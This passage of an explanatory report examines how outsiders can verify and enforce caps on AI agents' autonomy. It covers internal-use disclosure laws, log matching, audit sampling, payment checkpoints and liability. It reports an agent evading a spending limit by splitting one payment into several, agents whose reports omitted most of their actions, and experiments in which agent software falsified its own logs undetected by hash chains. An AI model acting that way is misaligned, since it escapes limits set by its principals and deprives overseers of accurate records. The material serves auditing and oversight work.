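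The cards would take developers little effort to produce because they already have most of the data, but publishing them is voluntary. Hadfield and colleagues hope that once one company publishes a card, others will feel they have to follow, and they think legislation might eventually require it. Anthropic has published figures on its own research, so companies will sometimes disclose such things, but any company can stop when the numbers become embarrassing.

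The choice of metric also matters. In Anthropic's February study, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January. A checker could learn almost nothing about a limit on unattended work from a card that reported only the median.

Charnock and colleagues ask more precise questions. They want developers to disclose whether their agents typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. They also ask what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what method. The proportion would directly test the invented developer's cap, and the method might expose reviewers who approve everything. They also want developers to list forbidden uses, such as agents putting code into live systems on their own.

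Charnock and colleagues recognize that such disclosures could reveal trade secrets. If a company reported moving much of its computing to internal research, its rivals might also feel pressure to speed up their own research. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or to auditors who have signed confidentiality agreements. They concede that this can't fully remove the reputational risk, so the developers with the most autonomous agents still have the strongest reason to disclose little.

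Outsiders with access can find things that a developer missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, who works at the evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. That kind of work could show whether the numbers on a card can be trusted. Internal use may leave no bank statement to check them against.

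### Laws on reporting internal use

Three US states have passed laws that make large developers report on internal use. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. It requires large developers to summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their most advanced models. They must send the summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to a California Legislature analysis. Under the bill's text, as reproduced by the law firm Sidley, they submit it confidentially. An amendment removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

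New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will send similar summaries every three months to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Reports of serious incidents must also state whether internal use was involved, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

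The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day and also requires confidential summaries every three months, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It goes further by requiring outside audits from January 1, 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for the companies concerned.

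These laws are the first regular way for a government to learn about internal use, but they weren't written to reveal how much autonomy AI agents have. A developer could let its agents do a quarter of its research unsupervised, judge the catastrophic risk to be low, and send a truthful summary that never mentions the unsupervised work. Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 doesn't specify what information about internal use a developer must disclose. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) predicts that California will still need a way to deal with AI that fully automates AI research. In October, DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

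The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a model has been used, including to develop and evaluate other models. But *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act itself covers systems that a company uses only internally.

At the federal level, the United States has promises and drafts. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits. The commitment is morally rather than legally binding, as the headline of Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, indicates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and had set January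 dates for control standards and board reviews. Auditors inside the companies could examine the approval records that no checkpoint has, if their contracts let them look at internal research and publish what they find.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external use. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require a developer to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would in effect cap AI autonomy in an activity that outside records miss. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the cap probably could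 not begin before mid-2028.

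## Combining the records to judge whether a cap is kept

When an agent leaves few traces at outside companies, a checker has to rely on the organization's own logs for the rest of the agent's activity. The checker can test whether those logs are complete by comparing them with the outside records.

Financial auditors check cash in a similar way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for auditing listed companies in the United States. Under PCAOB's *AS 2310*, an auditor should confirm a company's cash with the bank or read the bank's own information directly, rather than rely only on the company's books. The auditor chooses the items, sends the requests and receives the replies, so the company has little chance to alter anything. If a bank sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor asks the bank to resend it directly to the auditor.

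Calder's checker should likewise collect payment records directly from the two credential providers. If Calder forwards the files instead, the checker can follow PCAOB's *AS 1105*, which requires auditors to test whether the company modified outside records, or to test its controls over them. PCAOB also suggests asking banks about other dealings with the company, such as credit lines. A checker could ask each bank to list every card it has issued to Calder, in case Calder left one off its own list.

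A company may refuse to let the auditor contact its bank. ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit* explains that international standards then require the auditor to ask why, reconsider the risk of fraud and look for other evidence. An unreasonable refusal can affect the auditor's opinion.

A bank can confirm the full balance of an account, but no company holds a total of everything an agent did.

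### A matching procedure

1. Fix the cap. Write down which version was in force, which actions and dates it covers, which records are needed and who writes each one, and how they will lead to a verdict.
2. Obtain the organization's own agent logs for the period.
3. Obtain the outside records from the companies that hold them, and draw a random sample if there are too many to check.
4. Match the outside records to log entries, and log entries to outside records.
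5. Investigate every mismatch before reaching a verdict.

The first step comes from Zhao (2026), who in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls a claim auditable only if someone has specified these points in advance and the checker can obtain the records. The claim "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it doesn't specify them.

For the second step, the checker needs the log that the software writes for each action, not the agent's own summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared the two in 5,115 sessions and found that agents' reports mentioned on average only 9.4% of their actions. The log also needs the right fields. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one missing field, such as the approver's name, can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains.

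Even a detailed log can be false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made an agent's software falsify its own record in 28 test runs. In half of the runs, it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model never produced. A hash chain protected the record, with each entry containing a hash of the one before. The chain passed verification all 28 times, because it shows only that nobody changed the entries after the software wrote them.

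The matching therefore has to run in both directions. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, its audit sampling standard, notes that sampling recorded items can't reveal items that nobody recorded. To find gaps in Calder's log, the checker has to start from the outside records and look for the matching log entries. Checking the log's entries against the outside records finds entries for things that never happened.

Dai and colleagues tested two-way matching by keeping a second record, outside the agents' software, of every message to and from the model and every program started. Comparing the records under rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 planted alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records. They also found an unplanted fault in SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, which had left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. Calder's checker can expect to find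 less, because a credential provider records only payments.

Suppose Calder's two providers list 41 payments for March, which add up to the $19,500, and the agent's log lists 40. The checker matches 37 of them by transaction number, leaving four provider payments and three log entries unmatched. Two of those log entries lack transaction numbers but agree with two of the provider payments on payee, amount and minute. The third is a trial purchase with a mock payment provider, so no money moved.

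That leaves two payments signed with the agent's key that are missing from Calder's log. The software may have crashed before saving them, somebody may have deleted the entries, or another program may have used the key. Until Calder explains them, it can't use the log to prove that its agent did nothing else.

If all 41 payments had matched, the checker would have had some reason to trust the log about actions that no outsider recorded, assuming the log omits those actions as often as the ones outsiders do record. That assumption is plausible for software faults, but a dishonest company knows which actions outsiders record and could keep those entries intact while deleting others.

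### What a sample can find

Nobody needs to sample 41 payments, and a computer can compare far more. Sampling becomes useful when a person has to read the invoice or contract behind each record. Suppose Calder's agent leaves 20,000 outside records in a year. If a share *v* of them breaks the cap, a random sample of *n* records contains at least one violation with probability

1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records violate the cap and the checker samples 300 at random, the probability of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of records barely matters, so a sample of 300 would work almost as well for two million records.

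A sample of 300 with no violations gives the checker 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the visible actions break the cap, but some still could. If 20 of the 20,000 records were violations, the sample would catch at least one only 26% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching one would take about 3,000 records. Auditors can often tolerate the risk of missing a few violations. The PCAOB suggests that an auditor who relies heavily on a control might still accept deviations from it in up to 5% of cases. Calder's cap allows no deviations, so a single unapproved payment of $1,400 breaks it.

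The checker also has to sample the right unit. A checker who drew one of the five $1,000 payments for the freezer would find nothing wrong with it. For part 1 of the cap, the unit should be everything paid to one payee in one day, and for part 2 it should be a whole month. Every unit needs a chance of being selected. The checker may also pick out suspicious payments, which is a good way to find a breach, but the results can't be used to estimate how common breaches are.

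No sample can find a violation that left no outside record. If only 40% of the agent's actions cross a checkpoint and every violation is in the other 60%, then *v*, the share of recorded actions that break the cap, is zero, and the checker will find no violations even by reading every record. If only some violations cross a checkpoint, a sample can find them but is less likely to. For example, if 40% of actions still cross a checkpoint and 1% of all actions break the cap, but only a tenth of those violations cross a checkpoint, *v* is 0.25% and a sample of 300 finds at least one violation 53% of the time.

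The checker usually doesn't know how often the unseen actions break the cap. If 60% of actions are unseen, a sample of 300 visible actions with no violations is consistent with an overall violation rate from zero to about 60%. Finding another checkpoint that records some of the unseen actions can narrow that range more than enlarging the sample.

### How many flagged firms are violators

A regulator overseeing many firms would probably screen them before asking for anyone's logs. Suppose 1,000 distributors have caps like Calder's and 2% of them break theirs. The regulator flags firms whose bank records show agents spending above the limit. It correctly flags 90% of violators but also flags 5% of the other firms, perhaps because their managers approved the extra payments in software the bank can't see.

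| Expected number of firms | Break the cap | Keep the cap | Violators as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Flagged from bank records | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Also flagged by an independent signal with the same error rates | 16.2 | 2.45 | 87% |
| Also flagged by a signal that copies the first | 18 | 49 | 27% |

Only about 27% of flagged firms are violators, because so many firms keep their caps that even a small error rate produces many false flags (the base-rate problem). The flags are a good reason to ask the 67 firms for their logs, but not to penalize any of them. The 2% violation rate is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If 20% of firms broke their caps, 82% of the flags would be correct.

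Dai and colleagues asked three language models to say whether an agent's record had been altered. The models flagged 49%, 85% and 49% of the altered records, and 5%, 42% and 20% of the clean ones. If 2% of records in use were altered, only about 17%, 4% and 5% of the models' flags would be correct. Two-way matching did far better, with no false flags on 84 records, but a test of that size can't rule out a false-flag rate of 3.5%, at which only about 36% of flags would be correct.

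A second signal helps if its mistakes have different causes from the first signal's. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed the output of a failed software test to a pass before the model or the log received it. Their record of messages to the model therefore contained the same false result as the log. A separate record of how each program had ended exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide.

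Outside records could also agree only because they repeat the same statement by Calder. If Calder's software marks a payment as approved by the manager, the credential provider and the supplier may both store that mark. The PCAOB warns auditors that collecting more of the same type of evidence can't make up for its poor quality. The identity provider's log would be a better second signal if the manager has to confirm each large order there.

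Requiring two signals also reduces the number of violators caught, from 18 to about 16 in the table. A regulator should therefore use the second signal to decide which firms to investigate first, without dropping firms that show only one.

### Four common errors in matching

When an identifier is missing, both sets of records usually contain an unmatched entry with the same payee, amount and time, like the two pairs in Calder's March records. A person can match these by hand, but matching becomes guesswork when an agent makes hundreds of identical two-cent purchases an hour.

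Double counting happens because one purchase can leave a record with the credential provider, the bank and the supplier. If the checker added the providers' records for March to the bank statements, Calder's spending would appear to be $39,000. A list in which the same payees and amounts keep recurring is a sign of double counting, and counting each payment in only one kind of record fixes it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that services sign a receipt for each action an agent takes, and gives a rule for removing duplicates. Receipts count as one event if they share the same service key, access token, second, type of action, input and output. No service had adopted the scheme when the paper described it, but the rule is a good example of how strict to be. A looser rule that merged equal payments to the same payee on the same day would turn the five freezer payments into one and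 hide the breach.

Test traffic typically appears as log entries with no matching payment. If the checker counts these entries as real, a firm that tests its agent thoroughly will appear to break its cap every week. Accepting the label "test" without question is just as risky, since the agents that broke into outside companies in 2026 did so during tests. The checker should classify each action by whether it had an effect at an outside company.

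The last error is to judge spending against a cap that somebody rewrote afterward. Suppose Calder raises its monthly limit to $20,000 in April and gives the checker only the new version, which makes March's spending appear to be within the limit. The document's date or editing history may reveal the change, but Calder controls both. It is safer for Calder to give the auditor a copy of the cap, or send a hash of it to a public timestamping service, before the period begins.

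Checkers need the same discipline with their own rules. In one of their tests, Dai and colleagues flagged 37 of 115 clean records using the exemptions they had named beforehand. After they added exemptions written while reading the records, they flagged only one. Most of the 37 had the same innocent cause, so the additions were probably reasonable. But a checker who is allowed to add exemptions after seeing the mismatches can also explain away a real breach.

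### Three verdicts

The evidence can support one of three verdicts on each part of a cap: the checker found a violation, the checker found no violation within coverage, or the checker cannot tell. Coverage means the actions and dates for which the checker has reliable outside records.

One well-documented breach is enough to show that a cap is not kept, even if other records are missing. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose policy requires a signed-in person to approve each attachment before its agent emails it outside the firm. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a click on "confirm", but the firm's authorization server, which was supposed to hold every approval, had none. That email breaks the policy, provided the server's log is complete.

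For another email, the correct verdict is "cannot tell", because the server's log for that hour was lost and may have contained the approval. Zhao reaches the same verdict on an email that appears in the mail system's records but not in the agent's log, because a person could have sent it from the same account.

Showing that a firm kept its cap is much harder. Zhao proves this with two possible histories that leave identical records. In one, the agent kept to the policy. In the other, it also took a forbidden action that nobody recorded. A checker can't tell from the records which history is real, so a verdict that the policy was kept could be wrong. Zhao therefore allows the verdict "supported" only if the evidence covers every relevant action. Evidence about an agent with several ways to spend money will rarely meet that standard, so the most a checker can usually say in a firm's favor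 is "none found within coverage."

The table gives verdicts on Calder's cap for March. Part 5 defines approval, so the checker applies that definition when testing the other parts. The verdict on part 2 assumes that Calder, when asked, could not produce approvals for at least $9,500 of the payments.

| Part of the cap | Verdict | Deciding evidence | Outside the coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. $1,000 per payee per day | None found within coverage | Both providers' payment records | Other cards and wallets |
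| 2. $10,000 per month | Violation found | Payments of $19,500 across the two providers | Any further spending |
| 3. No new cloud accounts | None found within coverage | AWS's own log | Accounts opened on a public sign-up page |
| 4. No other agents or lent credentials | Cannot tell | Two payments signed with the agent's key but missing from its log | Agents that share a credential |
| 6. No authority beyond the cap | Violation found | The second $10,000 mandate and the administrator role | Credentials the checker doesn't know about |

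A report of "no violation of part 1" should also state that the checker examined all 41 payments through two named providers from March 1 to 31, and didn't examine other cards or wallets. Without those limits, the report would overstate what the checker established.

Some verdicts can also change as records expire. Han's definition of the verifiability gap includes the delay between a decision and its audit. By July, AWS's 90-day history would no longer cover March, and the verdict on part 3 might change to "cannot tell".

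If that verdict has no consequences, a firm that has broken its cap is better off losing its records. Zhao addresses this by reporting a lost log as a failure separate from the verdict on the policy. At present, losing a log wouldn't break any of the six parts of Calder's cap. Calder could add a seventh that requires it to keep the agent's log for a year and to authorize its banks, credential providers and cloud companies to answer the checker directly. The checker could then treat a missing log as a violation without knowing what was in it.

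## Enforcing a cap at a checkpoint

Discovering in July that Calder spent $9,500 over its limit in March doesn't reverse the spending. To prevent a breach, someone has to act while the agent's request is pending, or soon enough to stop the next one. Outside companies can respond in five ways, listed from mildest to harshest with approximate speeds.

| Response | What it stops | Who can do it | How fast |
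|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a human | One action, until a person approves it | Merchant, credential provider or card issuer | The request takes seconds, and the answer takes as long as the person does |
| Narrow the credential | Actions beyond a new, lower limit | Bank, or Calder's administrator through the identity provider or cloud company | A card at once; tokens already issued keep their scope until they expire |
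| Decline | One action | Any company that checks it | Seconds, before money moves |
| Revoke | Everything done with one card, mandate or token | The company that issued it, often at Calder's request | A card almost at once; a token may last until it expires |
| Freeze the account | Everything Calder does there, including its employees' work | Bank or cloud company, sometimes under a court order | Minutes if the company acts alone, often days if it waits for an order |

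Declining a payment above the limit can make things worse. After a refusal, Calder's agent split the freezer payment because it still had to buy a freezer and had no way to ask for approval.

Narrowing an agent's authority suits cases where something is wrong but nobody knows what. When the checker found two payments missing from Calder's log, the bank could have cut the limit on the agent's card from $1,000 per payment to $200 until Calder explained them. More generally, *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends shrinking an agent's authority as the evidence about its behavior gets thinner, and giving the agent no part in writing the policy.

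Revoking a credential doesn't undo what the agent has already started. If Calder's administrator disables the agent's cloud role, a server the agent started an hour earlier keeps running and adding to the bill until someone stops it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that tests of agent protocols include revocation in the middle of a long-running action, because a protocol that nominally supports revocation can still fail in that case.

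Freezing Calder's account is the harshest step, because it would stop its payroll along with its agent. If the agent has a card that nobody else uses, the bank can in most cases block that card instead.

### Bringing the manager back

AP2 has the most detailed procedure for asking a human. AP2's *Agent Authorization* defines four errors that a company can return when it checks a mandate:

- `invalid_credential` means that the mandate fails verification, for example because a signature is wrong. This is final.
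- `invalid_mandate` means that the mandate doesn't permit the requested action. This is also final.
- `unresolved_constraint` means that the company doesn't recognize one of the limits, or can't confirm that the purchase meets it. The purchase may go back to a person.
- `mandates_not_supported` means that the company doesn't accept mandates for this action. The purchase may continue by an ordinary route.

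Suppose Calder has added its own constraint to the mandate, a limit of $1,000 per payee per day. The agent paid the glove supplier $500 this morning and now tries to pay it another $640.

1. The agent signs closed mandates for the new order and sends the payment mandates to the credential provider.
2. The provider's software doesn't recognize the daily limit, so it must treat the check as failed. It returns a signed receipt with the error `unresolved_constraint` and a hash of the mandate it refused.
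3. The agent takes the order to the trusted surface, which shows the purchasing manager the supplier, the goods and the price.
4. The manager authenticates and signs closed mandates for this order.
5. The agent submits the new mandates. The provider now has the manager's approval of this exact payment and no open mandate to evaluate, so it issues the payment token.

AP2's *Flow Examples* describes this as turning a human-not-present payment into a human-present one, and a merchant can trigger it too. The refusal takes no longer than any other automated check, but the order then has to wait for the manager to respond, so one placed at midnight may wait until morning.

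The provider in this example asked for a human because its software couldn't interpret the limit. If it could, it would have found that $1,140 exceeds $1,000, and the definitions then point to `invalid_mandate`, which is a final error. So AP2 sends doubtful purchases back to a person and refuses those that clearly exceed the limit, even though those are the ones Calder's manager is supposed to review. After a final error, the agent can still ask the manager to approve a new mandate, but Calder has to build that step into the agent's software.

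An agent could also avoid mandates by buying from shops that don't check them. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for purchases by agents, partly prevents this. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, once a shop and the agent's platform have agreed to use mandates, the shop must refuse any checkout that lacks one. A shop that never agreed can still accept an ordinary card payment.

The card's issuer can step in there, because AP2 lets any party challenge a payment through existing systems such as 3DS2. In 3DS2, a bank asks the cardholder to confirm an online purchase, often in the bank's app. A challenge needs no mandate, so the issuer could challenge a payment on Calder's card today, but this doesn't help if the agent can read the codes the bank sends. Identity systems have a weaker equivalent, a 2023 extension to OAuth that lets a service reject a token and ask for a fresh login. This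 shows that the manager logged in again, but not that they saw the order. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), a draft that would have put limits and human-oversight requirements into agents' tokens, was due to expire in August.

A company that asked the manager about every action would wear the manager out. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that an agent act alone within its limits, ask at the boundary, and escalate or abstain outside them. When it is uncertain whether an action is within the limits, the agent may proceed only if the probability of its being within them reaches a threshold, which is higher for more severe actions.

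A simple way to set the threshold is to compare the cost of asking the manager, *c*, with the loss from a wrong payment, *L*. If the manager catches a share *k* of wrong payments, asking is worthwhile when the probability *p* that the payment is right is below 1 − *c*/(*kL*). With a perfect manager and $5 of the manager's time per request, the threshold is 97.5% for a possible loss of $200 and 99.9% for $5,000. If the manager catches only 13.6% of bad requests, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the thresholds fall to about 82% and 99.3%. Asking a careless manager about small purchases mostly wastes time, and a lower card limit would protect Calder better.

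### Who sets the limit

Whom a cap binds depends on who set it. Calder set its own cap, so its bank can enforce it against the agent but not against Calder. If the finance manager asks the bank to raise the card limit to $50,000, the bank will probably agree. To strengthen its promise, a company could tell the bank to wait 30 days before raising any limit and to notify the auditor first. That would prevent a hasty change, though Calder could still open an account at another bank.

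A payment network can impose a limit by contract, because it writes rules for banks, which pass them on to merchants and cardholders. A network could require a person to confirm any agent's payment above $1,000, and Calder could then exceed the limit only by paying some other way.

Card networks have changed behavior across a whole market like this before. In October 2015 they began charging the cost of counterfeit fraud in the US to whichever side, merchant or bank, had not adopted chip cards. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants with chip terminals was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. But fraud also moved from in-person to remote payments. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

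A government can limit Calder by law, and the limit then applies whichever bank or network Calder uses in that country, but legal limits take longer to write and are harder to correct. Only network rules and laws restrain a company that wants to exceed its limit, so an outsider who sees a bank enforcing a cap should find out who can lift it.

### What earlier payment rules achieved

The closest precedent for legally requiring human approval is strong customer authentication, which the European Union has required for most electronic payments since September 14, 2019. The payer must prove their identity with two independent factors, such as a password and a phone. For online payments, the approval must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. An open mandate may not have either yet, so it is hard to reconcile with the rule. Regulators postponed enforcement for online card payments until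 the end of 2020 because shops and banks weren't ready, and Britain postponed it until March 2022.

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in August 2024 that payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than payments without it, especially for cards. Card fraud was about ten times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule requiring strong authentication may not apply. Foreign payments differ in other ways too, so the rule probably explains only part of that gap. Criminals adapted by persuading people to approve payments themselves. An agent under an attacker's control could similarly use a false invoice to persuade Calder's manager to approve a payment.

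The European rule's exemption for small payments is designed to limit splitting. Online payments of up to €30 can go through without authentication, but the bank must require it again after five such payments or €100 in total, depending on which limit it uses. A similar running total for each payee would have stopped the freezer purchase at the second invoice.

India has tried something even closer to an autonomy cap. From October 1, 2021, its central bank required customers to authenticate each recurring card payment above 5,000 rupees, then about $67, while smaller ones could go through without this step after an initial approval. Many subscription payments failed when the rule took effect, and in 2022 Apple stopped accepting Indian cards for its App Store. The central bank raised the limit to 15,000 rupees in June 2022, and in December 2023 to 100,000 for a few categories, including insurance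 premiums. The original limit was too low for many ordinary uses, and a regulator that capped agents' spending would probably have to correct its first limit too.

Anti-money-laundering rules make banks watch for suspicious behavior as well as apply fixed limits, and the results are much less encouraging. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, published figures from 19 banks. In one year these banks spent about $2.4 billion on compliance, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports.

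The group wanted lighter rules, and a report that nobody follows up may still help a later investigation. But the numbers are an example of the base-rate problem. Banks also miss most of the crime. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system.

Outdated rules cause false alarms too. Guda and colleagues' identity-checking agents were still retrieving an old policy, so they demanded extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. An internal audit or routine observation revealed the problem, not a security test. If Calder raised its cap and one of its two credential providers kept the old figure, that provider would refuse payments the new cap allows.

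These precedents support enforcing a few numerical limits rather than asking banks to judge whether an agent is behaving suspiciously. A bank can compare $1,400 with $1,000 without error, but it has much less evidence for recognizing an agent that has escaped its principal's control.

### A ceiling on authority

Han argues that an institution's ability to verify its agents' decisions limits how much authority it can defensibly give them. Han distinguishes four levels of authority for an agent in finance: assisting, recommending, acting with approval and acting autonomously. A bank whose agent only summarizes a loan application needs little evidence afterwards, because a person makes the decision. If the agent itself refuses the loan, the bank must be able to explain the refusal and reconstruct how the agent reached it.

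In terms of Han's verifiability gap, the ceiling is the largest authority *A* for which the verification required, *R*(*A*), is at most *V*, the verification available. A more capable model doesn't raise the ceiling, because capability isn't in the formula. Han predicts that as agents improve, the authority that institutions give them will level off, and will do so earlier for higher-stakes decisions.

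A bank above its ceiling can restrict the agent, for example by requiring human approval of large loans. It can also keep better records of what the agent read and did, or store the exact model and data so that an auditor can rerun the decision. Han expects the records and copies to reduce speed, flexibility and scope. When an agent's explanations are unreliable, Han recommends limiting what it can do rather than reviewing its reasoning. This is a good argument for checkpoints, because a card limit works whether or not anyone understands why the agent wanted to buy something.

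One objection is that people can't reproduce their decisions either, and banks have long delegated lending to loan officers. The best reply is that the agents' failures are more likely to coincide. Han examined 24.4 million mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 and found that two automated systems made between 77.7% and 90.0% of all automated credit decisions each year. If one of these systems changed and nobody kept the old version, many lenders could simultaneously lose the ability to reconstruct past decisions. The data are evidence that lenders share systems, but not that such a loss has happened.

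The ceiling describes how much authority an institution can defend delegating, but institutions can delegate more. Han's experiments show how evidence disappears but don't measure how much authority banks delegate, so the leveling off is still a prediction. An outside company could enforce the ceiling by refusing whatever it can't verify. AP2's `unresolved_constraint` already does this for single payments.

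### Who may see the records

The easiest legal way to get Calder's records is with Calder's consent, which the proposed seventh part of its cap would provide. Without consent, access depends on who is asking for the records.

The US Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 generally requires federal agencies to use a subpoena, a warrant or another formal procedure to get a customer's bank records. But it protects individuals and small partnerships, not corporations, so Calder depends mainly on its contract with the bank and the limits of each agency's powers to protect its records. Banks can't tell anyone outside government that they have filed a suspicious activity report, so a checker who asks whether the bank has noticed anything odd may get no answer even if it has.

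The Stored Communications Act of 1986 separates the content of a cloud customer's files from records about the customer's use of the service. The cloud company generally can't volunteer either to the government, which needs at least a subpoena for basic account details and stronger legal process for the rest. The act lets the company give the records, but not the content, to private parties. In principle, AWS could therefore show Calder's role history to an auditor more freely than to a regulator, though its contract with Calder would normally forbid both. The act probably covers many hosted identity providers as well.

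European data protection law covers data about people, not companies, but an agent's records include a lot of personal data. The beaker token contains the purchasing manager's employee number, and an approval log records when that manager was working. A company in Europe needs a legal basis to share this data, such as a legal duty or a legitimate interest, and must share no more than the purpose requires. The checker could receive coded employee numbers and ask for a name only when an approval looks doubtful. An order from a foreign regulator doesn't by itself justify sending the data abroad. These limits also partly address the objection that agent identifiers enable surveillance, but only where courts enforce them.

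### Oversight and logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal rule on autonomy. For high-risk systems, *Article 14* requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy. *Article 26* requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk. The organization must also keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. AWS's 90-day history would be too short for this, so a user would have to keep a copy for longer.

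These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the act in a regulation dated July 8, which entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

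Calder's purchasing agent would almost certainly fall outside these rules, because the list of high-risk uses covers things like hiring and credit scoring, not glove orders. For systems on the list, authorities could obtain much of what a checker needs. Article 21, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to give authorities access to the logs it controls after a reasoned request. Users must also cooperate with the authorities.

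The act sets no numerical limit, so each company makes the first decision about how much oversight is proportionate. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that teams point to an organizational chart as proof of oversight. It says they should show a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the event that triggers intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened. Part 5 of Calder's cap covers most of this.

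American bank supervisors, by contrast, left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on managing model risk when they revised it in April 2026, calling the technology novel and rapidly evolving, as Guda and colleagues report. For now, banks must rely on their general risk management to cover agents.

### Who pays when an agent exceeds its limit

Suppose the agent orders a $3,000 centrifuge without approval, and Calder refuses to pay, arguing that the agent had no authority. A company is normally bound by what an employee does with its permission (actual authority). It can also be bound if its own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe the employee had permission (apparent authority). The supplier received a valid token and a working card and knew nothing about the cap, so it has a strong case if courts treat agents as they treat employees.

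The supplier's case would be weaker if it could have looked up the limit. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry that links each agent's key to a list of what the agent may do, including a maximum amount, permitted markets and an end date. A transaction outside those limits would fail to verify, as a card payment fails above the cardholder's limit. The proposal concerns companies that people own and agents run, but Calder could publish its $1,000 limit in the same way. Suppliers would then have a reason to check the limit, because a supplier that ignored it might not get paid.

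Contract law may move the same way. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations model law on automated contracting, which is binding only in countries that adopt it. The model law makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have realized, that the system was acting in an unintended way. That exception might count against a supplier that sold Calder 40,000 pairs of gloves.

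Liability to a regulator is harder to settle. Legal responsibility for agents and machines usually depends on what someone could have foreseen and which precautions they took, and the behavior of autonomous systems is hard to foresee. Reed and colleagues also point out that the developer doesn't know how the model will be used, and the user may never learn of the weaknesses the developer knows about. They would keep the user primarily responsible while recognizing that the other companies in the chain also shape the risk. The user shouldn't escape responsibility by choosing an unpredictable tool, so a cap that the user wrote and then ignored would be strong evidence against the user.

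Payment companies haven't settled how to divide losses among themselves. AP2 is meant to supply evidence that helps the networks set liability rules, but it doesn't set them. There is even less evidence where agents use only ordinary credentials. Yuthent (2026) notes in an Internet-Draft from July that these don't show that a particular action is within the limits a person signed.

### The case against private enforcers

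Making banks and online platforms enforce caps would give them power over which agents can do business, and they might exclude lawful users. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money transfer companies that it would close their accounts, citing the risk of money laundering. One of them, Dahabshiil, which many families used to send money to Somalia, had to go to court to delay the closure. A bank that faces fines when agents overspend may find it cheaper to turn away every customer with an agent than to check each one.

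Enforcement can also protect a company's own business. Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts. Online shops have security reasons to control automated visitors, but blocking them can also keep out competitors.

*Delegation Rights* models this conflict among a user, an agent provider and a platform. All three invest before they know how the others will behave. If the platform can block agents at will, it can wait until the others have spent money adapting to its site, then demand a share of the gains or shut them out. The user and agent provider anticipate this and invest too little. Giving users an unconditional right to send agents fixes that problem, but then the agent provider spends too little on safety because it doesn't bear all the harm a careless agent causes.

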